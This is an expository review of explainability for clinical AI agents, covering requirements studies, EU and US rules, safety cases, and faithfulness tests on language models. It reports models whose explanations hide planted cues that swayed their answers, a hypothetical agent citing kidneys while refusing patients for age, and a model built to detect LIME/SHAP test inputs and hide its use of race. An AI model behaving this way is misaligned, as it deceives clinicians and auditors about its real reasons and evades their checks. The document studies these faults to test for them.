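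Burge (2008), in *Design rationale*, found many advocates for recording reasons and many explanations for why engineers would not do it. After more than 30 years of research, it was still uncertain whether the practice was worthwhile. Many, perhaps most, of the systems researchers had built to capture rationale had received little or no empirical evaluation, and researchers had seldom asked practitioners what they needed. Burge thought researchers would have to find that out before they could expect anyone to adopt their methods.

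### Recording less, or having a language model write it

One way to reduce the work of documenting rationale is to record only what later engineers are likely to use. Falessi and a new group of colleagues tested this idea in *The value of design rationale information* (2013), which reports two controlled experiments with 75 master's students who carried out various tasks using documented decisions. The value of a piece of information depended on its category and on the task. Keeping only the items that the students needed at least half the time cut the documentation to about half its length.

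For the metformin service, a team that expects drug labels to change often might record which sentence of the label supports each limit, but not why it chose a particular database. This seems sensible for ordinary software, but in safety-critical work, how often people need a reason is a poor guide to its importance. Engineers may consult the reason for an incubator's six-second limit only once, when the manufacturer fits a stronger heater, but a baby could be harmed if the reason is missing. A team could always keep the reasons for safety limits and trim the rest.

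Language models can save much more time, because they can draft a rationale from code and old discussions in seconds. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues had five models write reasons for decisions in 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, then compared them with human experts' reasons. The models produced roughly two thirds of the experts' arguments. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's, but the researchers judged most of the others helpful.

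The value of the extra arguments depends on the reader. An engineer who is still choosing a design can use any good argument. A maintainer who wants to know why the original team chose a design may mistake an invented reason for a real one and preserve a feature that nobody needed. The experts' arguments are also an imperfect reference, because they are what people wrote in public, and nobody established that they determined the decisions. Newer models would probably match the experts more often, but no model can reliably recover a reason that left no trace in the code or the discussions.

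A team can avoid much of this problem by having the model interview the designers while they still remember their reasons, then asking them to correct its draft. The model does the writing that designers say they have no time for, leaving them to supply and check the reasons, which only they can do.

### How far the results reach

The controlled experiments are small. If each participant makes one decision, an experiment needs about 60 people with written reasons and 60 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 64% to 86% correct. None of these experiments had groups that large. Small experiments miss many real effects, and those that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the 22 percentage points measured in Rome.

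All the participants in Rome were students, as were about half of those in Shahin, Liang and Li's study. Experienced engineers might need written reasons less because they can guess them, or benefit more because they can see when the reasons no longer apply. The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, whereas maintainers work on a system for years and gradually learn much of what the documents would contain.

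Participants in Rome received either good reasons or none, which limits what the results mean for clinical agents. The researchers had prepared the materials carefully from real project documents and had no interest in misleading anyone. The results support asking the developers of a sepsis predictor to record why they chose its alarm threshold, because they can know their reasons and a successor can use them. They provide much less evidence about the predictor's own explanations, which may be fluent, plausible and wrong. To learn how engineers handle such explanations, an experimenter would have to give some participants a false rationale and count how many noticed.

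## Interview studies and regulations: what an explanation is required to contain

Someone has to decide what a good explanation contains before an experimenter can plant a false one and count who notices. Researchers have surveyed users, watched clinicians at work and drafted requirements, and regulators have written rules. Most of this work describes information that people can understand and use. Little of it addresses whether the stated reasons determined the decision, and hardly any includes a test for that.

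### What physicians wanted in 1980

Doctors wanted computers to give reasons for their advice long before learned agents reached hospitals. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about programs that give medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. Shortliffe had earlier developed MYCIN, a program that used written rules to recommend antibiotics. A footnote in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on MYCIN's history, gives the number surveyed as 200, but the survey's own report is the better authority.

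The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, averaging 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. These ratings don't show that the physicians valued explanations above accuracy, because the questionnaire covered only perfect accuracy, which they wouldn't expect from a human consultant either. Many also had to imagine the product they were judging, since 46% reported no experience with computers.

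Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive." An explanation can be understandable and persuasive without being true, but this risk mattered little for MYCIN, because the program could display the rule it was applying.

The chapter on MYCIN's history gives five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. An explanation needs different properties for different purposes. An engineer debugging Agent A, the hypothetical agent that refuses everyone over 80, needs to know that the agent used the patient's age. A manager who only wants doctors to accept the agent might be satisfied with a convincing sentence about kidneys.

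### Explainability as a non-functional requirement

Software engineers began to treat explainability as a requirement in its own right around 2019. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. Under their definition, a system must be explainable to a particular group, in a particular context, with respect to a particular aspect of the thing to be explained. For the metformin service, the group might be patients, the context might be reading a refusal at home, and the aspect might be why the service refused. The requirement would be different for the doctor who receives the case, since she may also need earlier test results.

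Under this definition, an explanation succeeds if it makes any typical member of the group understand the matter. It could be objected that a false reason can't make anyone understand a refusal, but a usability test would probably not detect that the reason was false. A patient refused by Agent A would read that her kidneys were the cause, repeat this false reason correctly, and be counted as having understood.

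In *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, Chazette and Schneider (2020) asked 107 software users in Brazil and Germany to imagine that a navigation app suggested an unusual route for a familiar trip. About 72% of the answers expressed interest in an explanation. Of the points respondents made about what it should contain, 53% concerned why the route had changed, 35% concerned specific information such as an accident, and 12% concerned how the software had worked out its suggestion.

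Two thirds of the respondents wanted explanations only on request. The drawback they named most often was unnecessary information, followed by annoyance. The respondents were comfortable with technology and were thinking about everyday apps, so the percentages may not apply to patients or doctors.

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) describes another problem with such surveys, which researchers call the "why-not mentality." People asked whether they would like an explanation tend to say yes because the drawbacks don't occur to them. The physicians' top rating in 1980 may partly reflect this tendency.

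### Watching clinicians instead of asking them

In a Norwegian hospital project, asking clinicians what they needed did not work. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a team for 18 months as it turned a trained model into a tool for clinicians. The model estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists usually cannot diagnose this movement disorder with confidence until a child is one to two years old. The researchers interviewed the developers eight times, sat in on ten of their meetings and spent 73 hours observing clinicians.

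The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. The team then gave three clinicians a prediction with no explanation for each new baby and waited for questions. It revealed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do next, to limit any effect on the babies' treatment.

The first prediction, a 1% risk, matched the clinicians' opinion, and they only shrugged. The second was also 1%, but the clinicians had seen slightly worrying signs. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen. The developers also watched one clinician settle a disagreement with two colleagues by replaying ten seconds of video, pointing but barely speaking, until they agreed that they saw the signs too.

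The team therefore added a graph of the predicted risk for every five-second stretch. The third baby's overall risk was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which they thought was probably a coincidence in the absence of other signs.

The hardest case was the eighth baby. The model predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was, "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another movement assessment, on which the baby did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the baby more closely.

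The clinicians never demanded technical explanations of the model, which surprised an explainability specialist on the team. Sporsem and colleagues propose a new category, "evaluative requirements," for what the clinicians wanted instead. These requirements specify what evidence the system must show and what users must be able to do with it, so that users can compare the output with their own assessment.

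The idea builds on the computer scientist Tim Miller's 2023 argument that systems should present evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one and defending it. For the metformin service, an evaluative requirement might be that a doctor who receives a refused case can open all the patient's filtration rates from the past three years, with their dates.

The graph gave the clinicians useful information but left most of the question of faithfulness open, because it showed which parts of the video the model scored as higher risk but not what the model had responded to there. The clenched fist was Hanne's own explanation, and the model might have responded to a shadow. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and trust it too much, or assume that they missed something whenever its output differs from their assessment.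 Without knowing whether the eighth baby later developed cerebral palsy, nobody can tell whether the model's output corrected the clinicians or misled them.

The study covers only nine babies and three clinicians, and two of its four authors were also informants. Its evidence that the clinicians couldn't describe their needs in advance is still fairly convincing, because it contradicted what the developers expected.

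An earlier comparison by Obaidi's group had found interviews the most efficient method, measured by how many distinct needs each participant named in the time spent. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison did not include observation and counted every need people stated, whether or not meeting it would have helped. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) examines an approach that needs no running system. Its 13 participants worked only from use cases, which are written descriptions of how people use a system. If needs like Hanne's appear only when a prediction conflicts with a doctor's opinion, participants can identify them from a use case only if its writer included such a conflict.

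Engineers have not settled whether requirements of this kind are functional. Sporsem and colleagues call evaluative requirements non-functional in their discussion and functional in their conclusion, and *Towards explainability as a functional requirement* argues against the usual non-functional label. The label matters because teams that develop software in short cycles often give non-functional requirements low priority. A requirement that names a specific output, such as a graph or a date, probably has a better chance of being kept until release.

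### A guideline for writing explanation requirements

A team that knows what its users need still has to write it down precisely. Obaidi and colleagues developed a guideline for this step. They collected 24 candidate properties of a good requirement from the literature, checked them in interviews with three developers, and dropped three of the properties. Then 20 practitioners rated the remaining 21.

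The final ten are unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Several overlap. Verifiability, singularity and completeness are probably the most useful for a clinical agent. Verifiability requires measurable criteria, and singularity limits each requirement to one aspect. A complete requirement specifies who acts, what triggers the behavior, what the system does and what should result.

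Practitioners often put correctness among their top five properties, but the guideline omits it. Obaidi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a requirement's wording whether it matches what users need. Omitting correctness is reasonable for a writing guide, but a requirement can then satisfy the whole guideline and still be useless. For example, "Every refusal must display the patient's height in centimeters within two seconds" would do well on all ten properties.

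The guideline comes with a software tool and a three-step workflow. An engineer enters a need, such as a complaint from an app review, and a language model drafts a requirement. The tool then scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests improvements. The engineer revises the draft by hand or with more help from the model. The tool distinguishes three ways to meet a need: replying to the user, adding an explanation to the app, and changing the system so that the need doesn't arise. The metformin service could do the last by checking for a recent blood test before the patient pays.

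In the first evaluation, six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds (p = 0.049). Since everyone used the tool second, practice may explain part of the gain. In the second evaluation, 18 developers rated how well formulated and how easy to implement the requirements were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between those written by hand and those written with the tool.

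The participants had the guideline even when they wrote requirements by hand, so the experiment tested only the tool, not whether the guideline itself improves requirements. One of the worst requirements the tool produced called for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, without specifying which parts were hard. The tool used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. A current model would probably write better drafts, but it still couldn't identify which parts had confused the user.

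Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, take the opposite view of correctness. They list nine requirements for systems that explain themselves, including understandable content, suitable timing and correctness. Correctness here applies to the explanation, not the requirement, and an explanation is correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its context. They also propose making correctness part of the definition of an explanation, along with a measurable contribution to the reader's understanding.

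Their correctness requirement would rule out Agent A's message about kidneys, because the message does not follow from a correct model of Agent A, which contains an age limit but no kidney limit. But someone first has to obtain such a model. Leue and colleagues argue that completely correct explanations are achievable because the systems they have in mind correspond to models from the ground up. That is plausible for their running example, a smart coffee machine, because engineers designed its states. For a learned agent, the only model certain to be correct is the file of parameters, and nobody can readily deduce from it a reason that a doctor could use.

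### Making a vague requirement testable

The requirement "The system shall explain its advice" lacks most of the properties in the guideline. It does not specify who receives the explanation, what the explanation must contain or what would count as a failure. For the metformin service, a team might replace it with four requirements that apply whenever the service refuses a renewal to a patient whose most recent filtration rate from the past twelve months is below 30.

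| Requirement | Check | Property it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The message gives the patient's latest filtration rate and the date of the test | A program compares both with the record | Factual accuracy |
| The message gives the label's limit of 30 and cites only grounds for refusal that appear in the approved tables | A program compares the stated grounds with the tables | Justification |
| At least 18 of 20 test readers can say what the patient should do next | The team tests the message with patients before release | None of the three |
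| If the message cites only the filtration rate, raising the rate to 45 or more and leaving the other facts unchanged turns the refusal into an approval | A tester edits and reruns 300 refused cases, and all must change | Faithfulness, in part |

The limits of 18 readers and 300 cases are examples, and a team would have to justify its own limits. The requirement about test readers is worth having even though a message that patients understand can still be false. The last requirement compares two runs. Agent A would fail it because it refuses its 84-year-old patient at any filtration rate.

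For this comparison, a tester has to change both the rate and the creatinine value it is based on. If the tester changes only the rate, the two values will be inconsistent, and the agent may react to the inconsistency.

The comparison can also miss an omitted reason. Suppose an agent refuses only patients who are over 60 and have a rate below 30. Raising the rate changes its decision, so a message that cites only the rate passes, although age mattered too. To detect the omission, the tester has to change facts that the message leaves out and check whether the agent still refuses. For metformin, tests against the table would catch this agent anyway. For a sepsis predictor, which has no such table, testing every combination of unmentioned laboratory values would quickly become impractical.

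### European law

The European Union's AI Act requires explanations in some cases, but its main rules for medical devices do not apply yet. The Act bans some AI practices and sets conditions for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital could interpret and use a sepsis score appropriately if it knew the score's error rates and the kinds of patients in the test data. Article 13 therefore requires usable information but not faithful explanations.

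Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't clearly require faithfulness either, since a hospital could accurately explain that a score had moved a patient down the queue without knowing which inputs had determined the score. It also applies only to uses in Annex III, so an emergency patient could invoke it over her place in the queue, but a diabetic generally could not invoke it over a medical device's decision to withhold metformin.

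The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of July 8, 2026, amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists both the Act and the amendment as in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III uses apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. These products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

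One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The missing standards matter for explanations because the Act itself gives little detail. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found its rules too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

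Medical devices may not stay under these rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves AI largely to each sector's own law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a similar change for medical devices.

European data protection law may come closer to requiring faithful explanations. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A message that passed the test of raising the filtration rate would provide some of this information.

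### American guidance and two voluntary standards

Under a 2016 US law, software that supports health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, methods, development data and validation results. It also recommends that the output identify missing patient information.

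In practice, the guidance calls for usable information, most of which describes the software in general. It includes no test of whether the facts on a doctor's screen determined the recommendation for her patient. This would be a requirement of faithfulness if the basis for a recommendation were taken literally, as whatever determined it.

Many clinical agents cannot use the exemption. It does not cover advice to patients or software that prescribes by itself. The FDA has also taken the view that doctors have no time for an independent review when a decision is urgent, as with many sepsis alarms.

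ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in 2025, describes methods for achieving explainability and relates them to the aims of different groups, from developers to end users. It offers guidance and does not oblige anyone to provide faithful explanations. However, the accompanying vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors that influenced a result, and adds that this does not mean arguing that the result was the best one. An explanation that fits this definition is faithful but need not justify the result, whereas Parnas's reviewers checked for justification and not for faithfulness.

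IEEE 7001, an engineering standard from 2021, comes closer to a test. It defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behavior, which implies that an explanation must be faithful. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At one level, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at a higher level they can ask what it would do in another situation.

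An assessor can establish a level largely by confirming that the function exists, so a high level doesn't guarantee true answers. But a function that answers "what if" questions makes its answers easier to check. A doctor could ask what the metformin service would do at a rate of 50, and a tester could run that case and compare the result with the answer.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's newest pilot relies on physicians' review of the agent's decisions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the state had allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The agent can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

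If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. After 500 cases without an error, the bound would be about 0.6%. These figures depend on Ladkin and Littlewood's strict assumptions, including that the physician catches every error. A bound of 0.6% would be too high for blood thinners but seems reasonable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm.

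This safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, because a physician can judge for herself whether a cream suits a patient. It would work less well for an agent that is better than its reviewers, as MAI-DxO was in simulated cases. When such an agent and a physician disagreed, the physician would often be wrong, and she would need some way to find out.

### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

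A developer can combine reviews, tests and explanations in a safety case, like those the FDA has requested for insulin pumps. Each claim in its argument rests on narrower claims and ultimately on evidence. Yan Jia, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York have built such arguments for learned clinical systems.

*Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (2021) starts with the hazard that a learned treatment policy might suddenly change a patient's vasopressor dose. It turns this hazard into a safety requirement, redesigns the model to meet it, and evaluates the result. This part of the argument doesn't need explanations, because anyone can compare one recommended dose with the next.

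*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) treats explanations as safety evidence for software that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. The paper starts from the problem that a learned model has no clear specification, written in advance, to check it against. Explanation methods can partly make up for this by indicating which inputs influence the model, so that clinicians can compare those inputs with medical knowledge. Jia and colleagues concluded that such methods are valuable but cannot assure safety on their own.

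For a sepsis predictor, part of a safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The alarm gives doctors on this ward useful early warning.
- **Narrower claim:** The model does more than detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis.
- **Evidence:** An explanation method ranks the model's inputs, and orders for blood cultures, which doctors place when they suspect a serious infection, come near the bottom.
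- **Assumption:** The ranking reflects what the model uses.

The developer could check the influence of the orders more directly by deleting them from the records and counting how many alarms change. The ranking is more helpful earlier, before anyone has thought of blood cultures, because a high position on the list would draw attention to them. If that lead proved false, the team would lose little time.

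Treating the ranking as proof that the model does not use the orders is riskier, because a wrong ranking could hide the fault that the safety case is supposed to rule out. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the ranking is faithful, ideally from experiments in which researchers know what the model used.

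## Laboratory tests of whether explanations match the agent's decisions

Faithful and unfaithful explanations can look identical, so researchers have to experiment on the agent to tell them apart. They change something, such as a fact in the patient's record, and compare the effect on the agent's decision with the explanation. Current language models often do badly in these experiments on medical questions, although some of the bad results come from flaws in the experiments.

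### Four tests and what they prove

| Test | A pass shows that | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact that the explanation names; the decision should change | The fact made a difference in this case | Whether other facts mattered too |
| Change a fact that the explanation does not name; the decision should stay the same | The explanation did not omit that fact | Facts and combinations of facts that nobody tried |
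| Replace the model's parameters with random numbers; the explanation should change | The explanation depends on what the model learned | Whether it describes what the model learned correctly |
| Plant a cue that changes the decision; the explanation should mention the cue | The explanation can reveal this kind of influence | Influences that nobody planted |

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming example of changing a named fact. A language model kept misstating the range of a function that generates random numbers. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the code used them. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with these names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the misleading names were almost certainly the cause.

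The repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a tester who runs each version only once may mistake this variation for the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points. A full investigation of one behavior, with 5 to 15 such edits, cost about $1 to $2, so a hospital could easily afford to investigate a sample of cases.

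Testers also have to choose between deleting a fact and replacing it. In the metformin table, a renewal request with no filtration rate on record goes to a clinician. If a tester deletes a rate of 26, a correct agent will send the request to a clinician instead of refusing it, but only because the result is missing. To learn whether the value mattered, the tester has to replace 26 with a value such as 60.

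### The metformin agent, with invented counts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly each concept in a question affected a model's answer with how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had affected it. They used a second language model to write realistic altered versions of the questions and a statistical model to estimate the effects. On medical questions, they found explanations that misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer.

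A simpler version of their comparison would work for the metformin agent. Suppose a tester collects 200 refused renewals from patients over 80 whose filtration rates are below 30 and who have no other contraindication on record. She raises each rate to 60, adjusts the creatinine to match, and runs the agent again. All counts in this example are invented.

| | Refusal becomes approval | Refusal stays | Total |
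|---|---|---|---|
| Message cites kidney function | 118 | 72 | 190 |
| Message does not cite it | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The messages cite kidney function in 95% of cases, but changing the kidney function value alters the decision in only 60%. These percentages could match even if the agent cited kidney function for the wrong patients, so the tester also needs the result for each case. Of the 190 messages that cite kidney function, 118 (62%) pass. Given the sample size, the true figure is probably between 55% and 69%.

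For the 72 failures, the tester then restores the original rates and changes each patient's age to 60. If 50 refusals become approvals, the agent's message about kidneys was misleading in those cases, because the agent accepts a younger patient whose kidneys are just as bad.

For the other 22 patients, she changes both the age and the rate, and 17 refusals become approvals. Either reason alone was enough to refuse those 17, so a message that cited only the kidneys was incomplete but gave a real reason. The last five refusals depend on something she hasn't tried changing, perhaps the wording of a patient's answer.

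A report that 38% of the messages failed would therefore combine 50 misleading messages, 17 incomplete ones and five unexplained ones. Many published tests stop after the first edit, so they cannot separate these groups.

### Planted cues in medical questions

Planted cues give the clearest results for written explanations because researchers know what changed the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave invented clinical evidence for it. They tested GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models.

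GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare assertion and 21% of the time after the invented evidence. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised the share of wrong choices by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points for attributing it to the patient.

Linzmayer and Elhadad checked a subset of 1,153 questions to see whether the models mentioned the planted sentence. GPT-5.4's visible answers omitted the assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of the answers that omitted it had adopted the wrong option. The answers omitted the invented evidence 52% of the time, but only 2% of the answers that omitted it had adopted the option it supported. An omission is a sign of unfaithfulness only if the cue changed the answer, so a test that only counts omissions will exaggerate the problem.

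The two downloadable models also displayed the reasoning they generate before answering, which omitted the planted sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. Another language model, given guidance on what to look for, read one model's reasoning and caught 78% of the decisions that a cue had corrupted, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% when it read only the visible answers. Leading companies withhold their models' full reasoning, so a hospital that buys one usually gets the less informative text.

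Reasoning text can also carry a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such passages from one model, cut each off at various points, and had the model continue from there with the cue removed from the question. The model still tended to reach the answer the cue had suggested. When the cue was invented evidence, it did so at least half the time once it had about a third of the passage, but when the cue was a bare assertion, it needed almost three quarters. The researchers had no matching passages from questions without a cue, so the late effect of assertions may partly reflect how this model normally settles on an answer.

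Turpin and colleagues made such tests well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then favored "(A)" on new questions and justified it with arguments about the question's subject, almost never mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Linzmayer and Elhadad, the rate at which these models disclosed the hints that influenced them was often below 20%.

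Newer models are less affected by some of these cues. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar pattern on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions, and found almost no effect. But when a hint openly named a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

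A doctor would need to be told about the hint if it came from an old note that a colleague had copied into the record and the agent had treated it as an established diagnosis. She would hardly need to be told if she had typed the hint herself.

### Why unchanged answers are hard to interpret

Other researchers remove or alter the evidence that an explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model support its answer with up to five reasoning steps, each quoting the question. They then blanked out the quotations one at a time, which changed the answer in only about 10% of cases.

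They also concluded that removing steps helped the models more often than it hurt them, but their figures don't support this. They compared the rate at which removals corrected wrong answers with the rate at which removals spoiled right ones. GPT-5 had given only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, so even a high correction rate meant few corrections. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

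In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 exam questions to six mostly small or older models, had them cite about five clinical concepts per question, and removed each concept from the question in turn. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong, a difference Bolla and colleagues call a "correctness paradox."

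Redundant evidence could explain much of this paradox. An exam question often contains several clues to the same disease, and a model that uses all of them will keep its answer when one is removed. A model that is unsure, and therefore more often wrong, may change its answer after almost any edit.

Random variation has the opposite effect on the figure. One model, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unedited question. If the runs with removals varied as much, chance could account for nearly all of the 28% of removals that changed its answers. The same is not true of MedGemma, which gave the same answer in 96% of repeated runs and changed it after 23% of removals.

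Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, checked models' reasoning as well as their answers. They altered clinical details in questions from four benchmarks, for example by changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". After that edit, one model still discussed the acute illness in its reasoning and gave the same answer. Across 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases.

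Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Failing to mention the edit is more worrying, though a good explanation may leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. A low rate of ignored edits isn't necessarily a good sign either. Meditron had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly.

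Exam questions are poorly suited to this kind of test because nobody has written down which edits should change the answer. The metformin table specifies this, so a tester can tell whether an agent is wrong to still refuse after an edit. A written decision rule makes the faithfulness test easier to interpret, even if the agent learned its own rule from data.

### Maps of important inputs

Many medical models produce no written reasons, so developers use separate methods to rank a model's inputs or color the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several of these methods by replacing the parameters of image-recognition networks with random numbers. Some of the resulting image maps changed, as they should. Others, including those from the popular guided backpropagation method, mostly traced the edges of objects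 and looked almost the same even though the network no longer recognized anything.

This kind of map could easily mislead a radiologist. A clear outline of a lung looks like evidence that the model analyzed the lung, but a model that had learned nothing could produce the same outline.

Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight mapping methods on chest X-rays. Their criteria included sensitivity to random parameters, agreement between repeated trainings of a model, and the ability to locate the abnormality. Every method failed at least one criterion.

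In 2023, Binder and colleagues reported two weaknesses in the randomization test. Meaningless maps can score well on it, because noise also changes when the parameters do. The usual way of randomizing a network, starting from its output, also preserves some of the original signal, so even a good map should change only partly. The test is therefore best at exposing gross failures and cannot reliably rank the methods that pass.

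In 2020, Slack and colleagues found a different weakness in LIME and SHAP, two popular ranking methods that feed a model many slightly altered records. They built a model that based its decisions on race but detected the artificial records and handled those without using race, so the rankings made it look harmless. Although this model was built to deceive, the result gives testers a reason to keep edited records realistic, as with the matching creatinine values in the metformin test.

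Researchers have not yet been able to avoid these problems by reading a language model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model three tools that describe what another model's internal values represent, and asked it to predict how edits would change that model's behavior. The predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never the causal link between them.

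### Treatment policies and later consequences

Explaining a treatment policy is harder because its decisions depend on what happens afterwards. Perera and colleagues note that clinical decisions have downstream effects that single-step predictions cannot model. Suppose a sepsis policy has to choose between more fluid and a vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure. These invented figures are the rewards that the policy's training has led it to assign to each action:

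| Action | Next four hours | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More fluid | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Vasopressor | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The policy chooses the vasopressor because its total reward is higher. Fluid would help more at first but might later collect in the patient's lungs. An explanation that cites low blood pressure could pass a test that changes the cited fact, since a patient with normal pressure might need neither treatment. But low blood pressure is just as good a reason to give fluid. The policy chooses the vasopressor over fluid because of the later rewards, which are not in the patient's record for a tester to edit.

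A ranking of inputs has the same limitation. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that urine output, an organ failure score, and the time since sepsis began were among the main influences on both a learned policy and clinicians. The list is medically sensible, but it does not explain why the policy gives a patient fluid now instead of four hours later.

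Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, tried to include the consequences. For each action, their system shows estimates of the future reward and of the future risk of breaking a safety rule. Separate networks learn these estimates after the policy is trained, and a tester can compare them with simulated outcomes. In two non-medical test environments, the error in the risk estimates stayed below 33.5%, which would still be a large error for a drug dose. Even accurate estimates of an action's consequences may not explain why the policy chose it, because the policy may choose an action with good consequences for unrelated reasons.

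In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) found no consensus on how to define or evaluate explainability. They sorted existing methods by whether each explains the agent's model, its reward, the states it encounters or its tasks.

Input rankings can still reveal faults that do not show up in results. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examined a policy in a simulation based on about 17,000 intensive-care records. The simulation sorts patients into 716 states and offers 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Gross calculated that the best possible policy would save 87.5% of the simulated patients and the worst would save 63.3%. The trained policy reached the 87.5% maximum.

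Gross then removed each input from the policy's network and recalculated survival. In a separate test, Gross shuffled each input's values between states to see how often the chosen dose changed. The shuffling test ranked the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours as the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspected that the policy had learned to adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

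The network may instead have used the previous dose to recognize which of the 716 states it was in, which would work perfectly in the simulation. With either shortcut, the policy could fail on real patients, whose measurements will not exactly match any of those states.

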